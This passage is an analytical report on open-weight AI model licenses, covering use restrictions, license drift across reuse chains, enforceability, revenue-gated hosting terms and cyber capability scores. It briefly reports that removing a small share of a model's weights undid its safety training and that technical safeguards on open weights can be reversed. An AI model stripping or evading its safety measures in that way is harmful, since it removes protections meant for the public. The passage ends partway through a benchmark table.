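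They also question whether use restrictions work. They released their own models under the Apache license, partly because someone who intends to misuse a model may ignore its license. On this view, the restrictions mostly burden people who don't intend any misuse. These people have to work out whether a broad or ambiguous ban covers what they want to do, and some may give up on research or socially useful projects.

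Doubt that use restrictions work doesn't explain the other labs' choices as easily, because none of them gave it as a reason. Ai2, DeepSeek and Google all emphasized what users would gain. But a company might not want to announce that its old safety terms did nothing, so this silence is only weak evidence that doubt played no part. The public evidence best supports competition for users as the explanation, with legal uncertainty as one of the disadvantages of restrictive terms. It gives the least support to the idea that labs changed their minds about misuse.

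### The case for keeping the clauses

The argument by Liu and colleagues, which divides users into those who would ignore a ban and those who never needed one, leaves out organizations that want to use a model in legal ways that its license bans. A hospital supplier might want to sell automated diagnoses without a doctor's supervision, or a police department might want to predict who will offend. Where that is legal, neither would think of itself as misusing the model, and both have lawyers who read contracts, so a ban could change what they do. A ban is much less likely to stop someone who writes malware, and a clause against breaking the law adds little to the law itself.

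If this is right, the useful clauses target lawful but contested uses by organizations, such as BLOOM's ban on using the model to predict crime. These clauses are also the most likely to put off paying customers. A company that sells to hospitals or governments has more reason to avoid a model whose license restricts medical or military use than one whose license forbids fraud.

Use restrictions can also affect people who never agree to them, because others can use them as a standard. McDuff and colleagues point to PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation. It prefers models that are very open but have a "license which does not allow unethical usage". If a public body buys software according to that preference, developers have a reason to keep use restrictions even if the market alone gives them none. The AI conference organizer AAAI has also made a research-only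 RAIL available to authors who publish at its venues.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of how AI can serve the public interest, similarly argues that RAILs help developers express ethical commitments and tell users what they expect, but can't govern later harms without broader oversight. The original proposal went further, presenting licenses as a way to control how people use a model.

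Developers can express the same commitments outside the license. Microsoft releases its Phi models under an open source license and asks users to comply with the law and take extra care in high-risk uses. Liu and colleagues separate the legal permissions they grant from the ethical responsibilities they think users have, which include getting expert oversight for professional judgments and checking the model's output. This keeps the license familiar while giving conscientious users much the same advice as a RAIL would.

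The developer gives up the ability to act when someone ignores the advice. Ai2 could have told a user who broke the ImpACT terms to stop, ended the user's rights and published the fact. Microsoft can object to a harmful use of Phi, but it can't withdraw permission from a user who has kept to the open source license.

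## What happens to release terms when models are reused

Developers copy and adapt models far more often than they write licenses, so the terms users see depend both on what the original developers chose and on which terms later developers keep. A lab can forbid surveillance in its model's license, but if someone fine-tunes the model and labels the result as MIT-licensed, the next user sees no ban. Researchers call this change in the stated terms license drift. Jewitt and colleagues call it license laundering when the new label removes or replaces a source's terms.

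### From dataset to application

In July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues traced license labels along 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model to an application. They took the links between datasets and models from Hugging Face metadata. To find applications, they searched GitHub for code that mentions each model, then analyzed the code to confirm that it loads the model. They identified the applications' licenses with ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts. The chains cover only 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications, so one popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains.

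The researchers sorted licenses into seven categories: permissive, copyleft, share-alike (milder copyleft, such as the LGPL and some Creative Commons licenses), machine-learning licenses, Creative Commons licenses that ban commercial use or modified versions, public domain, and unknown.

In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one item has no declared license, and this gap is often hard to see later in the chain. Of the chains that start with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8 percent continue to a model with a declared license. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 GitHub applications use, has an Apache tag, but nine of its 21 listed training datasets have no declared license and three have share-alike terms.

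The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a licensed model follows an unlicensed dataset. Asking a few dozen publishers to state their terms might help a lot, if they have the right to grant them. Books3, for example, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label that its compilers had no right to attach.

Among the 87,639 chains where every item has a license, those that start with permissive terms keep them from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time. For every category of terms that imposes obligations, the rate is less than 7 percent. For example, 15,678 chains started with share-alike terms, and 739 of them kept those terms through to the application. A permissive license usually replaces the terms that are dropped.

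The study compares license labels, which may not match the legal texts. It also covers only popular models that declare their training data, and about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face do. Models whose developers disclose their data may have better or worse licensing than the rest.

Some of the lost dataset terms may never have applied to the models. A US court held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was fair use, although acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. If training on a dataset is fair use, the developer doesn't need the dataset's license to train on it, and dropping its terms isn't necessarily a violation.

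### Where AI-specific terms disappear

Developers keep machine-learning licenses, such as RAILs and Llama's license, in 55.8 percent of the steps from dataset to model but in only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a license with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it do not.

Roughly 2.3 percent of chains that start with a dataset under a machine-learning license would keep that kind of license in both the model and the application. This estimate is the product of the rate from dataset to model (about 55.8 percent) and the rate from model to application (about 4.2 percent).

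The observed rate can differ for two reasons. First, the 4.2 percent covers all models with machine-learning licenses, including those trained on permissively licensed data, and models that inherited their terms from a dataset may pass them on more or less often than the rest. Second, an application can match the dataset by coincidence. Copyleft survives 0.9 percent of the first steps and 39.0 percent of the second, which multiply to about 0.4 percent, but coincidental matches can raise the observed rate. A GPL application counts as a match for a GPL dataset even if the model between them was MIT-licensed, and many programmers choose the GPL for unrelated reasons. Coincidences should be much rarer for machine-learning licenses, because hardly any applications use them.

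An earlier audit by the same team, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that license terms survived reuse even less often. It covered 362,424 links between models and applications, whether or not the models declared their training data. Only 0.4 percent of the applications that used a model with a machine-learning license kept that type of license. Across all licenses, 35.5 percent of the links involved dropping restrictive clauses in a way the researchers counted as a violation.

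The 35.5 percent violation rate depends heavily on how the researchers read machine-learning licenses. In their reading, any application that uses the model must include the original terms, even if its own code has a different license. Cases where a permissive license replaced a machine-learning one make up 84.9 percent of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5 percent. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which weren't designed for these licenses, the rate was 3.2 percent.

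Many of these applications may not be breaking any license. A program that loads a model by name usually downloads it from the model's own Hugging Face page when someone runs the program, and the GitHub project contains only the developer's code. An MIT label is accurate for that code, and the model is still available on its original terms, although the person running the program may never see them. But a company that puts the weights of a RAIL-licensed model inside its product must pass on the license's restrictions. The audits don't separate these two cases, so they are better evidence that users don't see the terms than that developers break them.

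### From one model to the next

Developers keep release terms much more often when they derive one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models, including 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. The license differs in only 14.98 percent of the pairs. It probably helps that both models are on the same site, with the same license field.

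When the license does change, it tends to change in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fits the changes, and 84 percent of the changes go from a higher-ranked license to a lower-ranked one. The Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 licenses and two RAILs are at the top, and several Creative Commons licenses and the GPL are near the bottom. Gemma's license most often changes to Apache or MIT.

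The researchers summarize this as a drift from restrictive and commercial licenses toward permissive and copyleft ones, often in violation of the parent model's terms. The ranking mostly fits that summary, but a generic OpenRAIL license and a non-commercial Creative Commons license both come below Apache, which means that some people who modify Apache models add restrictions.

The 15 percent may also understate the loss, because it appears to cover only pairs in which both models have a license tag. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) follows 880,057 models through successive generations and reports that half of the models derived directly from Gemma models, or from models tagged "other", have no license metadata. Newly written safety conditions usually carry the "other" tag, so they are especially easy to lose.

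The trend in downloads is different. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the share of Hugging Face downloads that went to models under open-use licenses was declining, mainly because licenses with acceptable-use policies were replacing them. Both trends can be real because a few large labs choose the terms on the most downloaded models, while thousands of people relabel derivatives that get little use. The download data also predate the release of Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer under Apache in 2026.

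### Permissive labels without license texts

Even permissive licenses require anyone who passes the work on to include the license text and the copyright notice. In February 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, by the same team, checked whether works labeled MIT, Apache or BSD contained them.

| Type of work | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
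| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both the text and the notice.

The researchers then took the few datasets and models that had both and looked for their copyright notices further along the chain. The notice reached the model in 16 of 58 cases (27.59 percent) and the application in 121 of 2,104 (5.75 percent). The 95.1 percent survival rate for permissive terms therefore measures only whether the license label was kept. The notice, the one thing these licenses require users to keep, is mostly lost, much as use restrictions are, though its loss has less effect on anyone outside the chain.

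The difference between the platforms fits their design, since GitHub's menu adds the full license text and Hugging Face's field adds only a label. On Hugging Face, 97 percent of the datasets and models that give licensing information put it in the README. The researchers warn that without the license text, a user may not have a valid license and could be infringing copyright. Google or Microsoft seems unlikely to sue someone for relying on an Apache tag it chose itself, but lawyers at a company using the model might still object to the missing text.

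### Why terms get lost

Companies that build software often use scanners that list every component and warn if one has a GPL license. These scanners rely on the package lists that programmers keep with their code, but a model usually appears only as a name in the code itself. Jewitt and colleagues know of no tool that traces that name from GitHub to Hugging Face and on to the training data.

Use restrictions are also hard to check automatically. McDuff and colleagues note that code scanning can show that a project uses a restricted model but is much less able to show how the project uses it. For example, a scanner could report that a model's license bans surveillance, but it couldn't tell whether a program that counts people in a video is surveillance or a way to manage queues. Copyleft is easier to check because it concerns the license on the new work, which anyone can look up.

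This may be one reason why applications keep copyleft terms more often than the terms of machine-learning licenses. In the 2025 audit, 25.3 percent of applications built on copyleft models kept the copyleft terms. Only about 6 percent of all application licenses were copyleft, so coincidence can't easily explain all of these matches, although programmers who like the GPL may also seek out GPL models.

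Another cause seems to be that developers pick familiar licenses without checking whether they are compatible. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that looks for a license compatible with everything an application uses. It found one for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications, so in most cases the developer could have chosen a compatible license.

Some developers of derived models may not have chosen their release terms at all. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, about 30 percent of the documentation pages for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and on average they are half as long as the parent model's page. When a training library generates the page, the person who uploads the model might never read the parent's terms.

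Finally, people who drop a term rarely face consequences. The original developer seldom finds out, and the people whom a surveillance clause protects have no way of knowing which model a camera system runs on. The researchers who measured the drift between models suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. But their data would look the same if most people didn't know about the terms, and the automatically generated pages make that explanation at least as plausible.

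### Whether the terms bind anyone

Losing release terms when a model is reused matters most if those terms were legally binding. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that many of them are probably not binding, at least in the United States.

They first question whether copyright protects model weights, as do Chae and colleagues. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. US copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

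Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no equivalent original.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the contract. Suppose a lab releases a model under a license that bans disinformation. One user accepts the license, fine-tunes the model and uploads it under Apache. A second person downloads that version and uses it to run a propaganda campaign. The lab may have a claim against the first user, but the second never agreed to the lab's license. If the lab held a copyright, it could act against both. License drift is more damaging if Henderson and Lemley are right, because the original license doesn't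 bind people who download a relabeled copy.

Even the claim against the first user might fail. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and a claim based on a contract that forbids copying uncopyrightable material comes close to that. US appeals courts disagree about how far this rule applies to contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most likely to fail. Narrow bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, have a better chance because they protect privacy or safety and are less about copying.

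When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no AI company had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its model terms, although some had suspended accounts. The use restrictions in Stable Diffusion's licenses would cover making non-consensual sexual images, but people made such images with it anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make them.

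Newman and Sawicki (2026) give AI terms more weight, arguing in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that they have far-reaching implications for US law and policy even though very few users read them. But they study generative AI services that require users to agree to terms before getting access. Henderson and Lemley also consider terms more practical for such services, because the provider can close an account without going to court.

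Courts have also enforced the conditions of open source licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and a 2024 French appeal ruling that awarded substantial damages for GPL violations. Both cases concerned software, where copyright is well established, so they don't settle the question for weights. If weights have no copyright, the audit's warning about missing license texts is weaker, because a user wouldn't need a license to copy them. The warning would still apply to the code and documentation that come with a model.

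Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest for someone who downloads a relabeled copy, and much weaker for a company that accepted the terms before downloading the original, for example through a gated download. They also acknowledge that terms can influence people without a lawsuit. A company may comply to avoid litigation it would probably win, and research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them.

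Like Liu and colleagues, Henderson and Lemley worry that the terms will deter careful people while malicious users ignore them. Llama 3.2's policy, for example, forbids bypassing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley also worry that policymakers will mistake the terms for protection, and would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban. Similarly, the criteria for AI systems as "digital public goods" put the "do no harm" requirement outside the license. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* attributes this partly to the difficulty of enforcing responsible AI licenses downstream.

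### Proposals for tracking adherence

To help people see which terms apply, Jewitt and colleagues propose that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licenses of a model's sources beside its own and warn users when those licenses conflict. Standard formats for listing the components of an AI system exist, but no tool fills them in automatically. Jewitt and colleagues also advise rights holders to back up restrictive licenses with contracts or gated access.

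*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on models with known metadata, that predicts license tags for 188,976 models that had none. These predictions could reveal likely license conflicts within a family of models, but they don't give anyone permission to use a model.

A complete record of the terms still wouldn't show whether people obey them. McDuff and colleagues, who want use restrictions to succeed, propose two ways to trace a harmful use to a particular model. A developer could build in a fingerprint, which is a secret input that gets a certain response only from that model, or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output. If a fake news site published watermarked text, the developer would know that its model had written it.

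The developer would still have to find out who ran the model, and a fingerprint helps only if the developer can send inputs to the suspected system. Neither method would reveal much about a system that a police department uses internally. Henderson and Lemley add that many researchers doubt whether anyone can reliably label and identify AI-generated content.

McDuff and colleagues also expect that some developers, because they lack ways to track use, will try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. That would replace a legal condition with a technical one, and users can often undo technical safeguards on open weights. In one experiment that Henderson and Lemley cite, removing three percent of a model's weights undid its safety training.

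The simplest proposal is a public forum for reporting violations, modeled on those where programmers discuss open source licenses. This would suit small teams that can't do their own monitoring, and it could catch uses that outsiders can see, such as a product advertised for a banned purpose.

Developers sometimes fix licensing problems when someone points them out. Wang and colleagues reported 60 license conflicts to the projects concerned. Developers confirmed 11 of them, including six that involved AI-specific licenses, and had fixed eight by the time the researchers wrote. But correcting a license label takes a few minutes, and a company that earns money from a forbidden use has much more reason to ignore a complaint.

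## Revenue limits on commercial use

A lab can easily find out when a company sells access to one of its models, because the company has to advertise the model to find customers, whereas a company that breaks a use restriction can usually keep quiet about it. In 2026 several labs rewrote their licenses to require model hosting businesses, which charge others to run or fine-tune a model, to negotiate before they start selling.

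### Why labs object to free hosting

When a cloud company sells access to a lab's permissively licensed model, both companies pay for the computers that run it, but only the lab paid to train it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cost $100 million and that running the model costs either company $2 per million tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for). If the lab expects to sell 50 trillion tokens, it has to charge $4 per million to recover its costs, while the cloud company makes a profit at $2.50.

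Hosting has become a large business. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models' share of Vercel's token traffic rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. These figures cover only one company's customers. Coding tools and AI agents also use far more tokens per task than a chat does.

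A lab could avoid the problem by keeping its weights private, but Interconnected, a technology blog, explains why that didn't suit Moonshot. The company's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot published the weights of later ones. When K3 came out, Moonshot was short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups. Some customers also won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers. Few of them could run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, themselves, according to analysts cited by Outlook Business. Moonshot therefore needs other companies to host K3, and it wants a share of what they earn.

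### How software companies dealt with cloud providers

Software companies had the same dispute with cloud providers earlier. 虎嗅网 notes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have changed their licenses since 2018 because cloud companies were hosting their open source products without paying for them. Redis followed in 2024.

| Company | License change | Response | Return to open source |
|---|---|---|---|
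| MongoDB | 2018: hosts must publish the code of their whole service | Amazon launched its own compatible database | None by mid-2025 |
| Elastic | 2021: from Apache to a choice of two restrictive licenses | Amazon started a fork, OpenSearch | Added the AGPL as an option in 2024 |
| HashiCorp | 2023: from an open source license to one that bars competing products | Other companies started a fork, OpenTofu | None by mid-2025 |
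| Redis | 2024: from BSD to a choice of two restrictive licenses | Amazon, Google and others backed a fork, Valkey | Added the AGPL as an option in 2025 |

The AGPL is an OSI-approved copyleft license that also covers software offered as an online service. A host that modifies the software must offer its users the modified source code but owes the original developer no money. So Elastic and Redis went back to allowing free hosting, as long as hosts share their changes.

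Both companies did so after the largest cloud provider had committed to a fork, so returning may have done them little harm. Elastic's co-founder Shay Banon gave roughly this reason, saying that Amazon was by then fully invested in OpenSearch and customers no longer confused the two products.

About 140 organizations pledged support for OpenTofu within six weeks of HashiCorp's license change, but they hadn't yet switched to it, since its first stable release came in January 2024. The count shows how quickly unhappy users can organize, but not how many users HashiCorp lost.

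Forks are less of a threat to an AI lab that tightens its terms than to a software company that does the same. Programmers can keep improving the last open version of a program, but improving an old model to match a new one means paying for much of the training again. A host that dislikes K3's terms can keep selling access to Kimi K2, whose license, as Willison quotes it, only requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. But to offer something as good as K3 without accepting its terms, the host needs another lab's model.

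### User limits before 2026

Meta's 2023 Llama license allows free commercial use by companies with fewer than 700 million monthly active users, and larger companies need a separate license from Meta, according to the technology news site Forkast. Only a handful of companies have that many users.

In 2023, Alibaba similarly required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply before using its Qwen models. It later moved many of them to Apache 2.0 to attract developers. Counting users makes sense for a company like Meta, which worries about rival consumer apps. It works less well for hosting, where a few thousand business customers can bring in a lot of money.

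### The 2026 licenses

The table lists the terms in order of release. Where a license has a revenue threshold, companies below it don't need permission.

| Model | Month | Who needs permission | Threshold | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April | All commercial users | None | – |
| MiniMax M3 | June | All commercial users | $20 million a year | Products that use M3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Hosting businesses | $20 million in any 12 months | The company and its affiliates |
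| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Hosting and work-assistant businesses | $50 million in any 12 months | The company and its affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Hosting and work-assistant businesses | None | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | Hosting businesses | None | – |

MiniMax has changed its terms the most. It released an earlier model, M1, under Apache 2.0, according to systems-analysis.ru, but later barred unapproved commercial use of M2.7. The M3 license still grants its basic rights only for non-commercial purposes and sets separate conditions for commercial use. All commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3", for example on a website or in the documentation. If their products earn $20 million a year or less, they must also email MiniMax once. Above that, they need written authorization. An appendix bans certain uses, including any military purpose.

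Moonshot AI's license for K3 has little effect on most commercial users. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to the model that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes products that use the model only for specific features, and companies that only pass requests on to another host. Companies of any size can use K3 internally for free.

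Once a company with a hosting business passes the threshold, it needs an agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", not just for hosting. A large cloud provider would therefore have to negotiate one to put K3 into its spreadsheet program. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule applies to anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

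Alibaba put a $50 million revenue limit in the license for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under an Apache license, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes this as a two-part strategy, with small models to win over developers and a restrictive license on the flagship. Alibaba also left some features out of the downloadable version of Max, which handles only text and lacks the model's one-million-token context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The smaller model's weights include all of its features.

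The Qwen licenses also cover "AI Work Assistant" businesses. Qwen's Flash-Next license defines these assistants as independent products mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It exempts translation tools, shopping assistants, and assistants built into products with another main purpose. Anyone can therefore build a business on the model, unless that business competes with one of Alibaba's.

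Flash-Next is an exception to the pattern of strict terms for flagships and open terms for everything else. It is a preview of Alibaba's next model design and much smaller than Max, but its license has no revenue threshold, so even a two-person start-up needs Alibaba's permission to host it commercially.

The French lab Mistral made the same choice for Large 4. Microsoft had promoted the previous flagship, Large 3, as fully open under Apache 2.0. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Large 4's license requires any company with a hosting business, whatever its revenue, to get a separate license before commercial use. Other companies can use the model in their products for free and don't have to display its name.

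Developers have copied the wording of revenue limits as well as the idea. The Qwen and Mistral licenses define a hosting business in nearly the same words as K3's. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 license uses K3's sentence about affiliates and aggregate revenue, but calls for a security review instead of a commercial agreement. The shared wording saves lawyers some of the work that each new license usually brings.

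### Product revenue and company revenue

MiniMax and Moonshot both set their revenue thresholds at $20 million, but they count different kinds of revenue. For example, one hypothetical company might earn $30 million a year solely from a translation app, while another, a cloud provider, might have $5 billion in annual revenue, of which $1 million comes from selling access to the model.

| Model | Translation company | Cloud provider |
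|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Needs authorization | Sends one notice |
| Kimi K3 | No permission needed | Needs an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No permission needed | Needs a license |
| Mistral Large 4 | No permission needed | Needs a license |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT) | No permission needed | No permission needed |

虎嗅网 compares MiniMax's rule to the terms of Unreal Engine, which game studios use for free until a game's revenue passes a threshold. The rule roughly ties the need for authorization to how much a company gains from the model. But MiniMax has to rely on the company to report its revenue honestly, and it is unclear what counts as the product. If a cloud provider sells access to fifty models through one service that earns $200 million, MiniMax could argue that the service is the product and that the provider needs authorization.

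Moonshot's measure is easier to check, because large companies usually publish their total revenue. However, the fee jumps sharply at the threshold. Suppose a hosting company earns $19.9 million in total, $3 million of it from K3, and Moonshot asks for 30 percent of K3 revenue once total revenue passes the threshold. If the company earned another $200,000 from some other model, it would owe about $900,000. A company in that position might turn customers away or drop K3.

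### Charging for the service and not the model

DeepSeek, by contrast, released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license on August 13, 2026, and announced higher prices for its own API, through which customers pay to use the model on DeepSeek's computers. The peak-hour price of a million output tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27. Mozilla puts the increase in output prices at between 2.3 and 4.6 times.

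DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that other companies couldn't match its costs, according to leaked meeting notes that 虎嗅网 describes. If so, DeepSeek doesn't need license restrictions to deter other companies from hosting its models, as long as its own price is low. Its new, higher price weakens this protection. A hypothetical host that spends 12 yuan per million tokens would have lost money by matching the old price, but could now charge 20 yuan and make a profit while undercutting DeepSeek at peak hours.

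DeepSeek's prices had been so low that they stayed well below Moonshot's even after the increase. In July, Fortune (2026) listed output prices per million tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Moonshot's K3. DeepSeek's new peak price is about a quarter of K3's.

Z.ai's accounts show that a lab can earn money while giving its main models away, as Z.ai did under the MIT license from GLM-4.5 until GLM-5.3. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, with 534 million from installing models on customers' own systems and 190 million from its API. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised API prices by 83 percent, and usage still grew by 400 percent. Free weights evidently didn't stop Z.ai from selling access, though this growth doesn't show that customers ignore prices, because demand for AI was growing quickly everywhere.

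### Why a gate aimed at a few firms can last

A ban on unapproved commercial use affects every start-up and freelancer who wants to build with the model. Most of them can't afford to negotiate, and the lab probably couldn't answer all the requests. MiniMax kept its ban for one release. On the Hugging Face page for M3, users thanked the company for listening to complaints about M2.7, and one welcomed a "vastly improved, community-friendly license".

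A revenue limit that applies only to large hosting businesses affects few companies, and those companies have lawyers who can deal with it. Everyone else can ignore it once they have checked that they don't run such a business. The lab can also offer something in return. DigitalOcean, a US cloud company, confirmed that it has a commercial arrangement with Moonshot. Its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, said the paid partnership includes help with running the model efficiently and early access to the next one, neither of which a host gets by only downloading the weights.

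K3's revenue limit depends less on copyright than a use restriction does. If a court ruled that nobody owns model weights, a host might be free to sell K3 without permission, but it would still want early access to the next model.

Meta kept its limit through several generations of Llama, and people still downloaded the models in huge numbers, which supports the idea that developers tolerate a limit they will never reach. Alibaba's 2023 limit is evidence against that idea, since the company dropped it from many models even though few firms could have exceeded it. The K3 clause is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell which limit it will resemble.

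The restrictions have also become broader. The Flash-Next and Large 4 licenses have no revenue threshold, so they cover small hosts as well as large ones. Small hosts are still a small minority of users, but they are less able than Amazon to pay for a negotiation. If a restriction's durability depends on exempting everyone who can't negotiate, the restrictions in these two licenses are less likely to last than K3's.

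### Competition from models without a gate

A host will pay for a gated model only if offering the model increases its profit. Suppose a host could sell $20 million of access to K3 a year and earn a profit of $10 million before paying Moonshot. If it offered only an MIT-licensed substitute, it would keep some of those customers and earn a profit of $8 million. The host would then pay at most $2 million for K3, or 10 percent of revenue. If more customers insisted on K3 and the substitute brought in a profit of only $3 million, the host could pay up to $7 million, or 35 percent.

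On some tests, the gap between gated and ungated models isn't large. In Mistral's comparison on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, Large 4 scored 19.7 percent, K3 scored 17.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT license, scored 14.2. A customer with routine work may not pay for K3's modest lead over GLM-5.3-Flash.

Large 4 doesn't fit easily with the idea that only the strongest models can carry strict terms. It scored 26 points on the broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 32 each, yet its restriction on commercial use covers every host. Mistral trained the model in Europe and markets it to organizations that want to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. Those customers may not see a Chinese model as a substitute, even if it scores better.

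Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* in September that Google and Meta had switched to the Apache license while Chinese labs at the frontier were becoming more restrictive. After Mistral's license and Meta's custom terms for Muse Spark Open, both from October, this split looks less like a difference between countries. Labs in any country seem more willing to restrict their largest models, although Flash-Next is an exception and DeepSeek has kept the MIT license throughout.

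### Vague words

Brand and Lambert point out that the GLM-5.3 license never defines "affiliates", which adds uncertainty and discourages adoption. The license also has a Chinese version, and the Chinese term has a legal definition. K3's license leaves the word undefined too. A large technology company might own a third of a hosting start-up with $2 million in revenue. Under K3's license, the start-up is far above the threshold if the investor counts as an affiliate, but otherwise it can sell K3 for years without asking permission.

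The phrase "meaningful control over the inputs" is also unclear. A tax program that uses a model to sort receipts gives customers almost no control, while a raw API gives them nearly full control. A chat product in which customers can type anything falls in between. K3's exemption for features inside a product may cover it, but KIberblick advises anyone building such a product on Large 4 to ask Mistral first.

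M3's definition of commercial use is the broadest, covering any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage" and listing examples. One user on the model's Hugging Face page complained that a strict reading would require permission for almost everything, while others believed the rule applied only to companies selling the model as a service. NVIDIA's catalog lists M3 as "ready for non-commercial use", although that may simply reflect the terms of NVIDIA's free trial.

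A company that already has reasons to hesitate may treat an unclear term as a refusal. Large hosts can negotiate a clear meaning in a contract, so the vagueness mostly affects mid-sized companies. The labs say they want these companies as users.

### What the gates have earned

There is little public evidence so far of companies paying under these terms. In July, Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot but not the percentage. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot has also held early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wants up to 30 percent of their K3 revenue. They had not reached an agreement at the time of the report.

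If hosts sold $100 million of access to K3 in a year and all paid 30 percent, Moonshot would receive $30 million. Moonshot's financial adviser put the company's annual recurring revenue above $200 million in May, before K3 came out, so these payments would be a useful addition to its revenue but not the main source.

A revenue share can also help a lab indirectly, by limiting how far hosts can cut prices. If running K3 costs a host $9 per million output tokens (again an invented figure), the host breaks even at $9 when it owes Moonshot nothing, but has to charge 9 ÷ 0.7, or about $12.86, when it owes 30 percent. Willison noted on the day of K3's release that seven providers were already selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and that most charged the same as Moonshot. Agreements could explain this, or the hosts may have copied the list price on the first day.

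How many companies a revenue limit covers depends on the market. Interconnected calls K3's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, had total revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. Inside China, the K3 and Qwen3.8-Max limits therefore mainly affect the big technology groups, such as the owners of Volcano Engine and Baidu's cloud.

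Signing an agreement also creates a legal risk for US hosts. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that courts might treat downloading open weights as an exempt transfer of information, so the government would struggle to block it. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction with a Chinese company, which US officials already have rules for blocking. Moonshot's request for payment may have made it easier for the US government to keep K3 off American clouds.

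## Safety conditions for capable open-weight models

A revenue limit applies to companies that sell openly, but someone who uses a model to break into computer networks may run it unseen on a private server. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. Safety conditions other than lists of banned uses therefore tend to apply before the weights are public, or to companies that are easier to find than an attacker. Z.ai tried several of these conditions with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14, 2026.

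### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, mostly on long programming tasks. The training included exercises in finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai hadn't intended the model to improve so much at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. The scores below come from the model's page on Hugging Face.

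| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and trigger known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
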